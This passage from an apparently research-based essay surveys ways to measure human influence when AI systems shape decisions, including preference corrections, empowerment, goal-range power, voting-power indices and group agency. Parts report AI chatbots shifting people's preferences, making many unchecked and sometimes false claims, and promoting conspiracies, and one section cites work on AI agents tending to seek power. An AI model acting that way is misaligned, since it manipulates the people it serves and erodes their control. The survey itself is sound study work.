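One correction is to record what people want before the chatbot can influence them. In the three towns, comparing the second year's hours with what residents wanted in the first year gives a gap of 10 hours and a slope of 0.5, the same as before, so the false improvement disappears. The comparison still doesn't show the fall in residents' influence, because the AI system has kept hours that the finance officer had set partly by residents' wishes. Detecting that fall would require checking whether later changes in what residents want, other than those the chatbot caused, still affect the hours.

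Old preferences also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last suitable poll. People who change their minds after learning something new would not want a council to follow their old opinions. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so it is too late to record many preferences before exposure to them.

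Comparing people who have used a chatbot with a group that hasn't been exposed to it helps separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary changes of mind. Suppose residents of towns with the chatbot used to want 50 library hours and now want 40, while in similar towns without it the figure has fallen from 50 to 47. If the chatbot was assigned to towns at random, the best estimate is that it caused 7 hours of the 10-hour drop. This estimate will be too low if people in the unexposed towns pick up the chatbot's arguments from friends elsewhere. Once every town has a chatbot, researchers can only compare one chatbot with another, as Kalla did.

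Neither correction shows whether the 7-hour change was bad. The chatbot might have told residents, truthfully, that the library is empty after six o'clock. Later regret could help to separate good changes from bad, and it leaves the judgment to the people affected. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me." But most users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Measuring regret would therefore tend to miss the most successful distortions. People also regret decisions that were their own but turned out badly, so regret is not always a sign of distortion.

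The most demanding correction is to ask whether people still endorse a preference once they are fully informed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of beliefs. Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs, and participants rated the one promoting the conspiracy as more informative. Later corrections reversed that version's effect. A town could likewise show residents the library's real visitor numbers, the case for longer hours and the chatbot's instructions, and then ask them again.

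Hewitt and colleagues apply the idea to whole populations by using deliberative polls as their standard. These polls survey a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after people talked to AI as it had in earlier deliberative polls. Unlike deliberation, however, talking to AI did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

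Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that matching a deliberative poll doesn't prove that people changed their minds for the same reasons. An AI system might also give people better information than the poll did and lead them to a different conclusion. That shouldn't automatically count against the system, so the researchers recommend investigating large differences one by one.

### Is any preference free of outside influence?

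All four corrections seem to require that people have preferences of their own, apart from the AI's influence. But parents, schools, newspapers and advertisers had shaped what residents wanted before any chatbot arrived, so nobody has authentic preferences if that means preferences free of outside influence. Even a deliberative poll depends on experts who choose what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process can be completely free of bias.

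But a measure of influence only has to compare kinds or amounts of outside influence, so it doesn't need such preferences. Amounts are easier to compare, and several of the experiments already compare AI with human persuaders or advertisements.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation of about 15 minutes, far more than anyone could check in that time. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People mostly took the AI's reasons on trust, even though they could in principle have inspected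 them.

Collective influence also depends on whether the effects on different people cancel out, so a weak influence that pushes everyone the same way can change what a society wants more than many strong ones that push in different directions. Suppose 1,000 local campaigners each move opinion in their own neighbourhood by 10 points, in unrelated directions. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, average opinion would typically move by only about 0.3 points. One AI system that moved everyone in the same direction by 1.9 points, the effect that remained after several months in those experiments, would move the average by the full 1.9 points.

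The direction in which an AI system shifts people's wants also matters. In the three towns, the hours residents wanted fell by 5, 10 and 15, which brought them exactly to the hours the AI system was going to keep. Measured agreement would not have improved in this way if their wants had moved just as far in directions unrelated to the system's plans. To check for this, a county could have an auditor store the system's draft budget at the start of the year, before residents start discussing the budget with the chatbot. If residents' wants then move toward the draft more than those of an unexposed group do, the county should not treat the improved match as evidence of residents' influence.

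## Can influence be measured by the range of goals people could attain?

An AI system can shape what people want, so measures that rely on current wants can mislead. An alternative is to measure what people could bring about if they tried, whatever they currently want. If a resident could get the library to open on Sundays, lend out tools or stay as it is, she has some power over it, regardless of which she prefers. AI researchers have proposed several measures of this kind for other purposes, such as designing robots that help people. All of them treat influence as a capacity, which is the second rival to the working definition.

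### Influence in bits

Counting the actions open to someone isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, dealt with both problems by borrowing from information theory. They treat the link between what an agent does and what it later perceives as a communication channel, and define *empowerment* as the capacity of that channel:

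Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the definition uses the mix of actions that makes it largest.

Suppose a resident sets the library's closing time by pressing one of four buttons. If each button sets a different time, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons set the same time, she can choose among only three times, and her empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If all four set the same time, it is zero. Unreliable buttons also lower empowerment. If she has two buttons that each work on 90% of presses and otherwise set the other button's time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

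The definition covers only results that the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never notice any effect, you don't know you have that control. Likewise, voters who changed a regulation without learning that it had changed would have no empowerment over it. Later versions avoid this by replacing perceptions with the state of the world.

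The formula does not include what people want, so it can rate useless options above useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. An assistant can offer a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each move, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives eight options per move and 9 bits of empowerment in all. Or the assistant can disable the switches and let the person reach any one of the four goals with certainty. There are then only 13 possible histories (one of four goals reached at one of three moves, or none reached), which gives 3.7 bits, so an assistant built to maximise the person's empowerment would offer the switches instead.

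### An average over possible goals

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published a measure, which they call POWER, that includes goals without picking one. A reward function gives every state of the world a value, so it represents one thing that an agent might want. To calculate POWER, an analyst takes a wide range of reward functions, works out how much reward the best possible plan would earn under each, and averages the results. (The full formula also leaves out the reward from the present state and rescales the total.)

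Suppose every outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, and a person picks the best one available. POWER, the average value of the outcome they pick, is 1/2 with one outcome available, 2/3 with two, and k/(k + 1) with k. Each extra outcome therefore adds less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents would seek power, and proved that agents that plan optimally tend to. Assuming optimal planning makes sense for that question, but applying the same assumption to people means assuming that everyone knows exactly how the world works and never makes mistakes.

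### Power as the number of attainable goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for mistakes and ignorance. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from explicit axioms. This formula measures *goal-range power*, which is how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably.

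A goal is a set of world states. For example, the goal "the library opens on Sundays" is the set of all states in which the library opens on Sundays, whatever else is true in them. A goal can be on the list even if nobody holds it.

The next step is to calculate the person's capability C for each goal. If the goal is already attained, C is 1. If the process has ended without attaining it, C is 0. Otherwise C is the average value of C in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. So C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. For example, a resident who wants Sunday opening might need the council to accept her petition, which is 80% likely, and then to pass the proposal, which is 50% likely. If γ is 0.9, C is 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.324. These probabilities come from a model of the world and a model of how the person would behave if she had that goal.

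Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for C, one of which is that C must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. The axioms don't fully determine the formula, so Heitzig and Potham make what they call "a pragmatic choice" of the simplest formula that fits.

Finally, they combine the capabilities into the person's individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliable attainment. The axioms determine most of this formula.

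| Axiom | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to; each contributes separately; unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals of some function of C |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
| Discounting all capabilities alike never changes which situation gives more power | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
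| A person's powers over two unrelated matters add up | The logarithm |

Heitzig and Potham give a separate argument for ζ = 2. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, I is −(ζ − 1) log₂ k. They think this should be the negative of the score for complete control, which is log₂ k, and that requires ζ = 2.

With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two outcomes for certain has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. A second person, who can attain any of four outcomes with probability one half, has log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits. The result is sensitive to ζ. If ζ were 1.5, the second person would have half a bit.

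The next table compares the three measures in a world with four possible outcomes, each of which is a goal. It ignores discounting.

| What the person can do | Empowerment | POWER | Goal-range power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one outcome is certain | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Nothing; all four are equally likely | 0 bits | 0.50 | −2 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |
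| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Choose among four certain outcomes | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |

Empowerment is the same for the coin tosses as for the two certain outcomes, because the result still shows which toss the person chose. Heitzig and Potham prove how the two measures are related when someone makes a single choice without mistakes and each outcome is a goal. If ζ is 1, goal-range power is at least as large as empowerment. If ζ is 2, it is at least as large as an adjusted empowerment, which subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. For the coin tosses, the adjusted empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The relation can fail for someone who makes mistakes, because channel capacity doesn't account for them.

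In the first two rows, the person has no influence under the working definition, yet their goal-range power differs by 2 bits. The measure therefore partly reflects how predictable the world is. A society's score could fall because its weather became more erratic, even if its people had as much influence as before.

Overlapping goals can also make a powerless person appear powerful. If a single outcome is certain and satisfies three goals at once, C is 1 for all three and the person has 1.58 bits of power without being able to change anything. Dahl's man on the corner, who tells drivers to keep right when they were going to anyway, would score well on this measure. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that every possible history should satisfy exactly one goal, which removes the problem. The 2026 axioms require only that every state satisfy at least one goal.

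### The remote control without labels

In the earlier example, a person receives a remote control that could do anything, with no explanation of the buttons. If it has 1,024 buttons with different results, her empowerment is 10 bits whether or not the buttons are labeled. Labels don't change her POWER either, because it assumes she follows the best possible plan, which is to press the right button. But they would raise her goal-range power from −10 bits to 10, because without them she can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of attaining any particular goal.

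Heitzig and Potham work through a small version of this case. A robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot has committed to what each button does, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit of power. If it keeps its plan secret, the person presses at random and has −1 bit, which is worse than the 0 bits she would have if the robot did task A without asking. A robot that maximised this measure would therefore label the buttons.

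In that calculation, the person expects the worst from the robot unless it has made a commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because of the incentives it gives the robot, not because it is realistic. Anyone measuring the power of actual people would have to find out what those people know and how they behave.

The same approach accounts for how having too many options can reduce a person's power. Suppose that, for any goal, a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, she has 1.6 bits of power with 4 options, 2.4 bits with 19, and only 1.5 bits with 100. Her empowerment would keep rising, from 2 bits with 4 options to 6.6 bits with 100.

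Labels can also be wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. One delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails. The other works the same way but swaps the two results, so the person never gets the goal she intended. In both cases, the outcome gives 0.9 bits of information about which goal she had.

This case is also a problem for the working definition. With swapped results, the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something different, so she has influence under that definition, although it is useless to her until she works out the swap. Under a measure of goal attainment, she has no influence.

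### Benches and data centres

Modelling people's limits doesn't stop the measure from giving trivial options as much weight as important ones. Suppose a resident can decide whether a data centre comes to town and, separately, which of 1,024 colours the council paints its benches. She has 11 bits of power, 1 from the data centre and 10 from the colours. If she loses her say over the data centre, she has 10 bits left, the same as if she had instead lost half the colours.

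This follows from the axiom that it doesn't matter which goals the capabilities belong to. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others can distort the measure. As an alternative, they consider making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes the need to list goals, but the result then depends on how finely someone describes the world. If the description distinguishes 2,048 colours instead of 1,024, the resident gains one bit. In their 2025 paper, they had advised against single-state goals partly because such goals cause problems when someone refines the model.

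The obvious remedy is to give important goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system could weight goals by its changing estimate of what people want. But this would bring back the problem that AI can shape what people want. If a chatbot persuaded residents to care only about benches, the weight on benches would increase, and losing their say over the data centre would barely lower their measured influence. Fixing the weights before the AI system is introduced would be safer, although someone would still have to decide what matters.

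### Whose model?

C is a probability calculated from a model, so its accuracy depends on the model's. Suppose a resident has two goals, and the model assigns each an 80% chance of success. Her calculated power is 0.36 bits. If the true chance is 20% for each goal, her actual power is −3.64 bits.

Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. So modelling human behaviour answers the remote-control objection but adds another possible source of error. The risk is greater if the AI system under study supplies the model, since it may overestimate how well people can use what it offers.

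Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial way out that uses records of what happened. Over many sessions with an AI system, an analyst finds the share P in which users attained the goal they were pursuing, and the average number K of the N listed goals that a session satisfied, intended or not. The chance of satisfying a goal by accident is q = K/N. They prove that the outcomes reveal at least this many bits about users' goals:

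P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

With four goals, one satisfied per session and a success rate of 80%, the measure is 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. If users succeed only 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, it is zero. Comparing success with chance also accounts for overlapping goals. When every session satisfies every goal, P and q are both 1 and the measure is zero.

The formula gives 0.42 bits even if users *never* attain their goals, so an analyst has to check that P is above q. More importantly, the analyst has to know which goal each user was pursuing, and the main attraction of these measures was avoiding the need to know that.

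### Power that nobody uses

On these measures, a resident who could overturn the budget but never tries still has power over it, because C describes what would happen if she pursued that goal. The First Nations citizens who could vote in Australia but often didn't would have scored similarly to everyone else, which is the result Wodak objected to.

Empowerment is even further from actual behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that even an agent seeking empowerment would not follow the mix of actions that achieves the channel capacity.

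Goal-range power can come closer to measuring influence, because Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour can include habits. Suppose a person can choose A or B. Whatever her goal, she follows an AI system's recommendation of A 90% of the time, and otherwise she acts on her goal. Her capability is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so her power is log₂(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.014 bits. If she always acted on her own goal, she would have 1 bit.

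Whether this is the right answer depends on why she follows the recommendation. If she would ignore it as soon as she cared about B, the model should reflect that, and her power returns to 1 bit. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to observe people who disagree with a recommendation.

### Beyond small simulated worlds

The published calculations of goal-range power come from small artificial worlds. In the 2025 test by Heitzig and Potham, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid of cells. A robot didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach and tried only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour in a world with one person, one robot and a short list of goals that the researchers specified.

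Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated several measures for 50,000 randomly generated situations, in groups of 50. Each situation offered one choice among eight actions, with five possible outcomes. In 57.8% of the groups, the situation with the most empowerment was also the one in which outcomes revealed most about the person's goals. In 41.8%, the situation in which outcomes revealed most about the person's goals was also the one with the most goal-range power. Chance would give 2%, so the measures are clearly related, but which situation gives a person the most power often depends on the measure used, even though the simulation contained no useless switches or swapped results.

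*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment in larger settings for AI agents that act through text, but its estimates describe the agents' influence, not people's. Heitzig and Potham (2026) promise a companion paper on estimating their measures at scale and testing them empirically, but a search in December 2026 did not find it. They also propose a way to combine individual scores across a population, which depends on whose influence should count.

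For simple services, a town could estimate C without a model of the world. It could recruit volunteers and randomly assign each one to try to get a pothole filled, correct a tax bill or have a person review a parking fine. The town would then know each volunteer's goal, and volunteers with other goals would show how often potholes get filled anyway.

Suppose the success rates are 80%, 80% and 40%, which gives 0.53 bits. After an AI system takes over the services, they are 90%, 90% and 10%, which gives 0.70 bits. By this measure residents have gained power, although they have nearly lost the ability to get a human review. The town would do better to publish the three rates than the total. It couldn't use the same method for its largest decisions, such as whether to accept a data centre, because it makes each decision only once and can't draw lots over who gets to influence that decision.

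## Whose influence should be counted: individuals, institutions or humanity?

A single voter in a large election almost never changes the result, although the voters together decide it. Influence over the same election can therefore look negligible or complete, depending on the unit of analysis. Possible units include the median person, the worst-off group, organisations, states, and humanity as a single agent.

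### One voter in a million

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose gave the first definition of voting power based on the rules alone. As *LS Penrose's limit theorem* explains, it is the chance that a voter is pivotal when everyone else votes by coin flip, which is also what the Banzhaf index measures. For a large number of voters, n, this probability is about

√(2/π) × 1/√n ≈ 0.8/√n

Suppose a million people vote between two options, each independently and with an equal chance of choosing either. The probability that one person's vote decides the result is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. If all million changed their votes, the result would change every time, apart from ties. If the electorate grows to four million, each voter's power halves, the sum of all voters' power doubles from about 800 to 1,600, and the electorate as a whole still decides the result. The same change can therefore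 count as a loss of influence, a gain or neither, depending on whether we measure each voter's power, the sum of their power or the power of the whole electorate.

The coin-flip assumption makes individual voters look too powerful. It implies that about 95% of elections with a million voters would finish within 0.1 percentage points of an even split. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) rejected the assumption in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, using American and European election results, and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, not 1/√n. If one party's vote share had a standard deviation of 5 points, a voter among a million would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of being decisive, a hundredth of Penrose's figure, although the electorate as a whole would still decide the outcome.

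Treating states as the unit creates a similar problem. If a country of one million people and a country of four million each have one vote in an international assembly, their citizens have unequal influence. Under Penrose's assumption, a citizen of the smaller country has twice the influence of a citizen of the larger one, so the larger country should have twice the voting power. In the pattern that Gelman and colleagues found, the ratio of influence is closer to four, so they consider votes in proportion to population basically fair.

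### Groups that cannot act

An electorate decides everything only if its rules let it reach decisions. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) proposed measuring this ability as a group's *power to act*, the share of all possible voting patterns in which a proposal passes. Five members voting yes or no can produce 32 patterns. A proposal passes in 16 of them under majority rule and in only one under unanimity.

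Coleman also distinguished two kinds of power that each member has. The *power to prevent action* is the share of passing vote patterns that the member could defeat by switching to no. The *power to initiate action* is the share of failing vote patterns that the member could make pass by switching to yes.

| Rule for five members | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
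|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act for the group | 31/32 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Majority | 16/32 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Unanimity | 1/32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| One member decides alone | 16/32 | 1 for that member, 0 for the rest | 1 for that member, 0 for the rest |

A unanimity rule gives every member a veto but leaves the group almost unable to act. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) found the same trade-off at the International Monetary Fund, where special decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has total power to prevent these decisions, but every other measure of the largest members' power is close to zero. John Maynard Keynes warned during the negotiations over the Fund that such a rule would limit America's power to make changes as much as it increased its power to stop them.

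The distinction also applies to human vetoes over AI. If a budget passes only when a council and an AI system both approve it, the council's power to prevent action is 1, but its power to initiate action is only 1/3. Counting only the veto would wrongly suggest that people were fully in charge.

The first row of the table describes a problem Coleman noticed with public nuisances. Any one of five farmers can pollute a shared stream, but stopping the pollution usually takes a majority. Similarly, any firm in an industry might be able to hand its decisions to AI, but restraining all the firms would take a collective decision. Each firm would have a great deal of power over its own choice, while the industry would have less power over the overall result.

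The power to act doesn't show who is acting. It is 16/32 whether a group of five people decides by majority, one member decides for the group, or that one member is an AI system.

### Institutions run by AI

Firms and ministries make many of the decisions that matter most, so an analyst has to decide whether their influence counts as human. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions for being an agent, which he developed with Philip Pettit. An agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like things to be, and be able to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions through its accounts, its targets and its management. List argues that firms and states really are agents because social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of these organisations without attributing goals to them. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't qualify, because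 treating them as one agent wouldn't explain anything better.

List describes group agents as non-human and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. On this view, a firm is non-human even when its staff are people, so replacing them with AI doesn't change that.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives more weight to a group's members. He uses "group agency" only for groups of human beings, which can act only if their members knowingly play their parts. Members can do so unwillingly, since someone who takes a job to avoid starvation still knowingly contributes to what the firm does. A firm that replaces its workers with AI systems no longer needs their cooperation, but it still needs its directors and shareholders to cooperate. If AI systems took over those roles too, the firm might still meet List's three conditions, but it would not be a group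 agent in Pettit's sense.

One reason to keep counting an AI-run firm or ministry as human is that people may still set its aims and be able to close it, though they may not have this control in practice. Coleman's later work suggests a way to check. According to Leech, Coleman multiplied a member's power inside an institution by the institution's power in society.

Suppose nine farmers vote by majority on how much water to release from a reservoir. Three of them form a co-operative, settle their position by majority and then cast their three votes together. The table gives the probability that each farmer or the co-operative is decisive.

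| Arrangement | The co-operative | Each of its members | Each other farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No co-operative | None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Members decide how the co-operative votes | 0.78 | 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 | 0.16 |
| An AI system decides and ignores the members | 0.78 | 0 | 0.16 |

If influence were counted by organisation, the last two rows would look the same, even though the three members have lost all their influence. But if the AI system always voted as most members wanted, they would keep their 0.39, like people with a faithful AI proxy. The co-operative's influence is human to the extent that its votes depend on what people want.

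Organisations might also become influential agents without anyone intending it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of any system in it. An index that counted organisations' influence as human by default would also count such an agent's influence as human.

### Is humanity an agent?

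Humanity does poorly on List's conditions. Billions of people have beliefs and goals, but no procedure turns these into beliefs and goals of humanity. States can coordinate through treaties, but they sign and keep them as separate agents.

In one of Pettit's examples, strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing determines what they would have done if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. Unlike a club or company, they have no way of working out what to do in new situations, which a group agent needs. Pettit also requires a group agent to be able to make and keep commitments, and nobody has the authority to make one on behalf of all humanity.

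*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes that AI should follow the "will of humanity", meaning the futures that humanity would choose if it had the agency to do so. The proposal allows for a range of futures, so it doesn't require everyone to agree. But even among three people, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so an analyst would need to choose a way of combining billions of people's wishes before comparing outcomes with that will.

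Measuring humanity's influence doesn't require settling this dispute. *Abilities and Obligations* (2023) argues that a group can have abilities without being an agent, although a group as large as humanity cannot have obligations. Similarly, under the working definition of influence, only individual people need to have wants, not the group.

Humanity could still have little influence by this definition, even without AI. Everyone near the polluted stream might want it clean while each farmer keeps polluting because the others do. If the pollution would be the same whatever they all wanted, they have no collective influence over it. An index for humanity therefore needs a baseline from before AI took on many decisions. Without one, researchers may attribute old failures of coordination to AI.

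### If a few people hold all the influence

Suppose a town has five neighbourhoods of equal size, and its library's hours depend on what each one wants. The table shows how many more hours the library would open under three arrangements if residents wanted 10 more. In the second arrangement, the separate effects of the five neighbourhoods are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 hours.

| Who wants 10 more hours | Equal influence | Three neighbourhoods dominate | One neighbourhood decides |
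|---|---|---|---|
| All five neighbourhoods | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All except the most influential | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Only the median neighbourhood | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Only the least influential | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 8 hours in every case. Moving from equal influence to domination by three neighbourhoods even raises the median, while the least influential neighbourhood loses all its influence.

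By one account, human influence is intact in the last column because the hours still depend on what people want. They would not if an AI system set them. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement separates these two cases. The distinction matters to anyone worried about humanity losing control of civilization altogether.

By the other account, most human influence has been lost, because four-fifths of the residents could change their minds without any effect. The total of 8 doesn't reflect this loss because it is measured by changing everyone's wants at once, including those of the only neighbourhood that affects the result. Concentration also makes the total fragile. If the ruling neighbourhood handed its decision to an AI system that ignored its wants, the total would fall from 8 to 0 in one step.

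Both answers are partly right, but calling the first result "collective human influence" without qualification would mislead most readers. As a simple check, the second row shows how much of the total would remain without the people who have most of it.

Reporting only the distribution would be just as misleading. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007) treats equal voting power and the sum of everyone's voting power as separate democratic aims. It describes voting weights for the Council that would give citizens of different countries almost equal power at any required majority from 51% to 99%. Yet the sum of citizens' power falls as the required majority rises towards about 77%, even though each citizen's share stays almost equal.

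### Heitzig and Potham's aggregate

Heitzig and Potham propose a single figure that gives most weight to people with little power. It combines the goal-range power I of each person, measured in bits:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone in the population, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with no bits of power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 3 bits adds 1/8. The logarithm converts the sum back into bits, and the minus sign makes P increase with power.

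Two people with 3 bits each give a sum of 1/4, so P is 2. Two people with 6 bits and 1 bit give a sum of 1/64 + 1/2, so P is about 0.96. The second pair has more bits in total, seven instead of six, but a much lower P.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they do for their individual measure. P must treat everyone alike and rise when anyone gains power. It must also rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, because Heitzig and Potham want the measure to focus on disempowerment. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms determine nearly everything in the formula except ξ.

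The choice of ξ is a value judgement, and it can reverse a ranking. If ξ is 0.1, the unequal pair scores −0.67 and the equal pair −0.70. At higher values, the measure strongly protects a person's last bit of power. With ξ = 1, if one of two people with 1 bit each falls to zero, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. With ξ = 3, no gains for seven others could make up for such a loss. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

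This emphasis makes P a poor measure of total human influence. If one person in a population of 1,000 is all-powerful and the other 999 have zero bits, P is −9.964. If an AI system takes over and all 1,000 have zero bits, P is −9.966. P is therefore almost the same under a human dictatorship as under a complete loss of human control.

P can also miss power that people have only as a group. In Penrose's election, a single voter has about −1 bit of goal-range power over the result, almost the same as someone watching a coin toss has over how the coin lands. The million voters together could choose either result with certainty, so as a group they have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention that P could instead include the power of every group to attain shared goals. That would be hard to calculate, since even 20 people can form more than a million groups.

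### When the population changes

Adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers P. If a third person with 3 bits joins the two who already have 3 bits each, P falls from 2 to about 1.42, though nobody has lost anything. When everyone has the same power and ξ is 1, the formula reduces to

P = I − log₂ n

Doubling the population therefore costs one bit. For eight billion people with 3 bits each, P is about −30.

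One repair is to add log₂ n back. The equal group then scores 3 bits whatever its size, and the pair with 6 bits and 1 bit scores 1.96. But the repaired measure no longer satisfies the axiom about all-powerful newcomers, and removing weak people still raises the score. If the person with 1 bit dies and the analyst drops them from the calculation, the score rises from 1.96 to 6.

The analyst could prevent this by comparing the same people in both years and counting anyone who has died as having no power. This works for a study lasting a few years, but over decades most of the people on the list would die, and the analyst would have to decide how to add new generations. Heitzig and Potham expect large populations to raise such problems, along with the question of who counts as human. Even for a town, the analyst would have to decide whether to include children, migrants and people elsewhere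 whom the town's decisions affect.

### From groups to the people in them

A total for a town or country can also lead to false conclusions about individuals. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds for the people within them.

Suppose two towns each have 100 residents who appeal against a council decision, some of them using an AI assistant.

| Town | Appeals with AI | Success with AI | Success without AI | Overall success |
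|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastby | 80 | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| Westby | 20 | 10% | 50% | 42% |

The town that uses more AI has the higher success rate, so someone who saw only the first and last columns of figures might conclude that AI helps people get decisions changed. Yet within each town, people who use AI succeed much less often. The difference between the towns could come from their councils. (The figures within each town don't prove that AI harms an appeal either, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it.)

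The same mistake is possible with income groups or countries. Even if policy responds strongly to what low-income people want on average, some of them may have no influence. It is also a mistake to infer that a group has little influence because each of its members has little. In Penrose's election, a million people who each have almost no influence can together decide the outcome.

### Reporting the total with its distribution

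A report on human influence should therefore state whose wants the researchers varied and give both the total and its distribution. For the library, that means all four rows of the table. For a country, it would mean the effect of everyone's wants together, the same figure without the most influential group, and the figures for the median and least influential groups. The report should also give the size of the population and state whom it excludes. Organisations should have their own entries, with an estimate of how far their decisions depend on the wishes of members, owners or voters. If the report uses P, it should show the result for more than one value of ξ.

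Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they estimate the influence of 20 groups with some error and then pick the lowest figure, that figure will usually be too low, because the lowest estimate is often one that erred downwards by chance.

Researchers need more data to measure the influence of particular groups or individuals than to measure a total. A survey of 1,000 people can estimate a percentage for the whole population to within about 3 points, but for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the margin is about 10 points. A random survey of 1,000 people from a population of a million has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten most influential, so researchers would have to look for those people separately.

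## When people and AI decide together, how much is due to the people?

After an analyst settles whose influence to count, they may still struggle to tell which outcomes those people influenced, because people increasingly make decisions together with AI. Suppose a council receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit in a year. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each claim, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. She overrides the system on 200 claims. On another 1,000, she accepts the recommendation but would have decided the other way without it.

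The simplest way to attribute the outcomes is to remove one party and see what changes. If the AI's recommendations took effect without the reviewer, 200 outcomes would change. If the reviewer worked without the AI, 1,000 would change. On the other 8,800 claims, the reviewer and the AI would each have reached the same result alone, so removing either one changes nothing.

Philosophers call such outcomes *overdetermined*, meaning that they have more than one sufficient cause. The counts alone don't show how to divide the credit for them. The reviewer accounts for 2% of the outcomes if the AI gets the credit for all 8,800, and 90% if she does.

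We could also compare what happened with what would have happened if a party had decided differently, instead of removing that party. The reviewer makes the final decision, so each of the 10,000 outcomes would have been different if she had clicked the other button. By that test she caused them all, including any she approved without opening the file.

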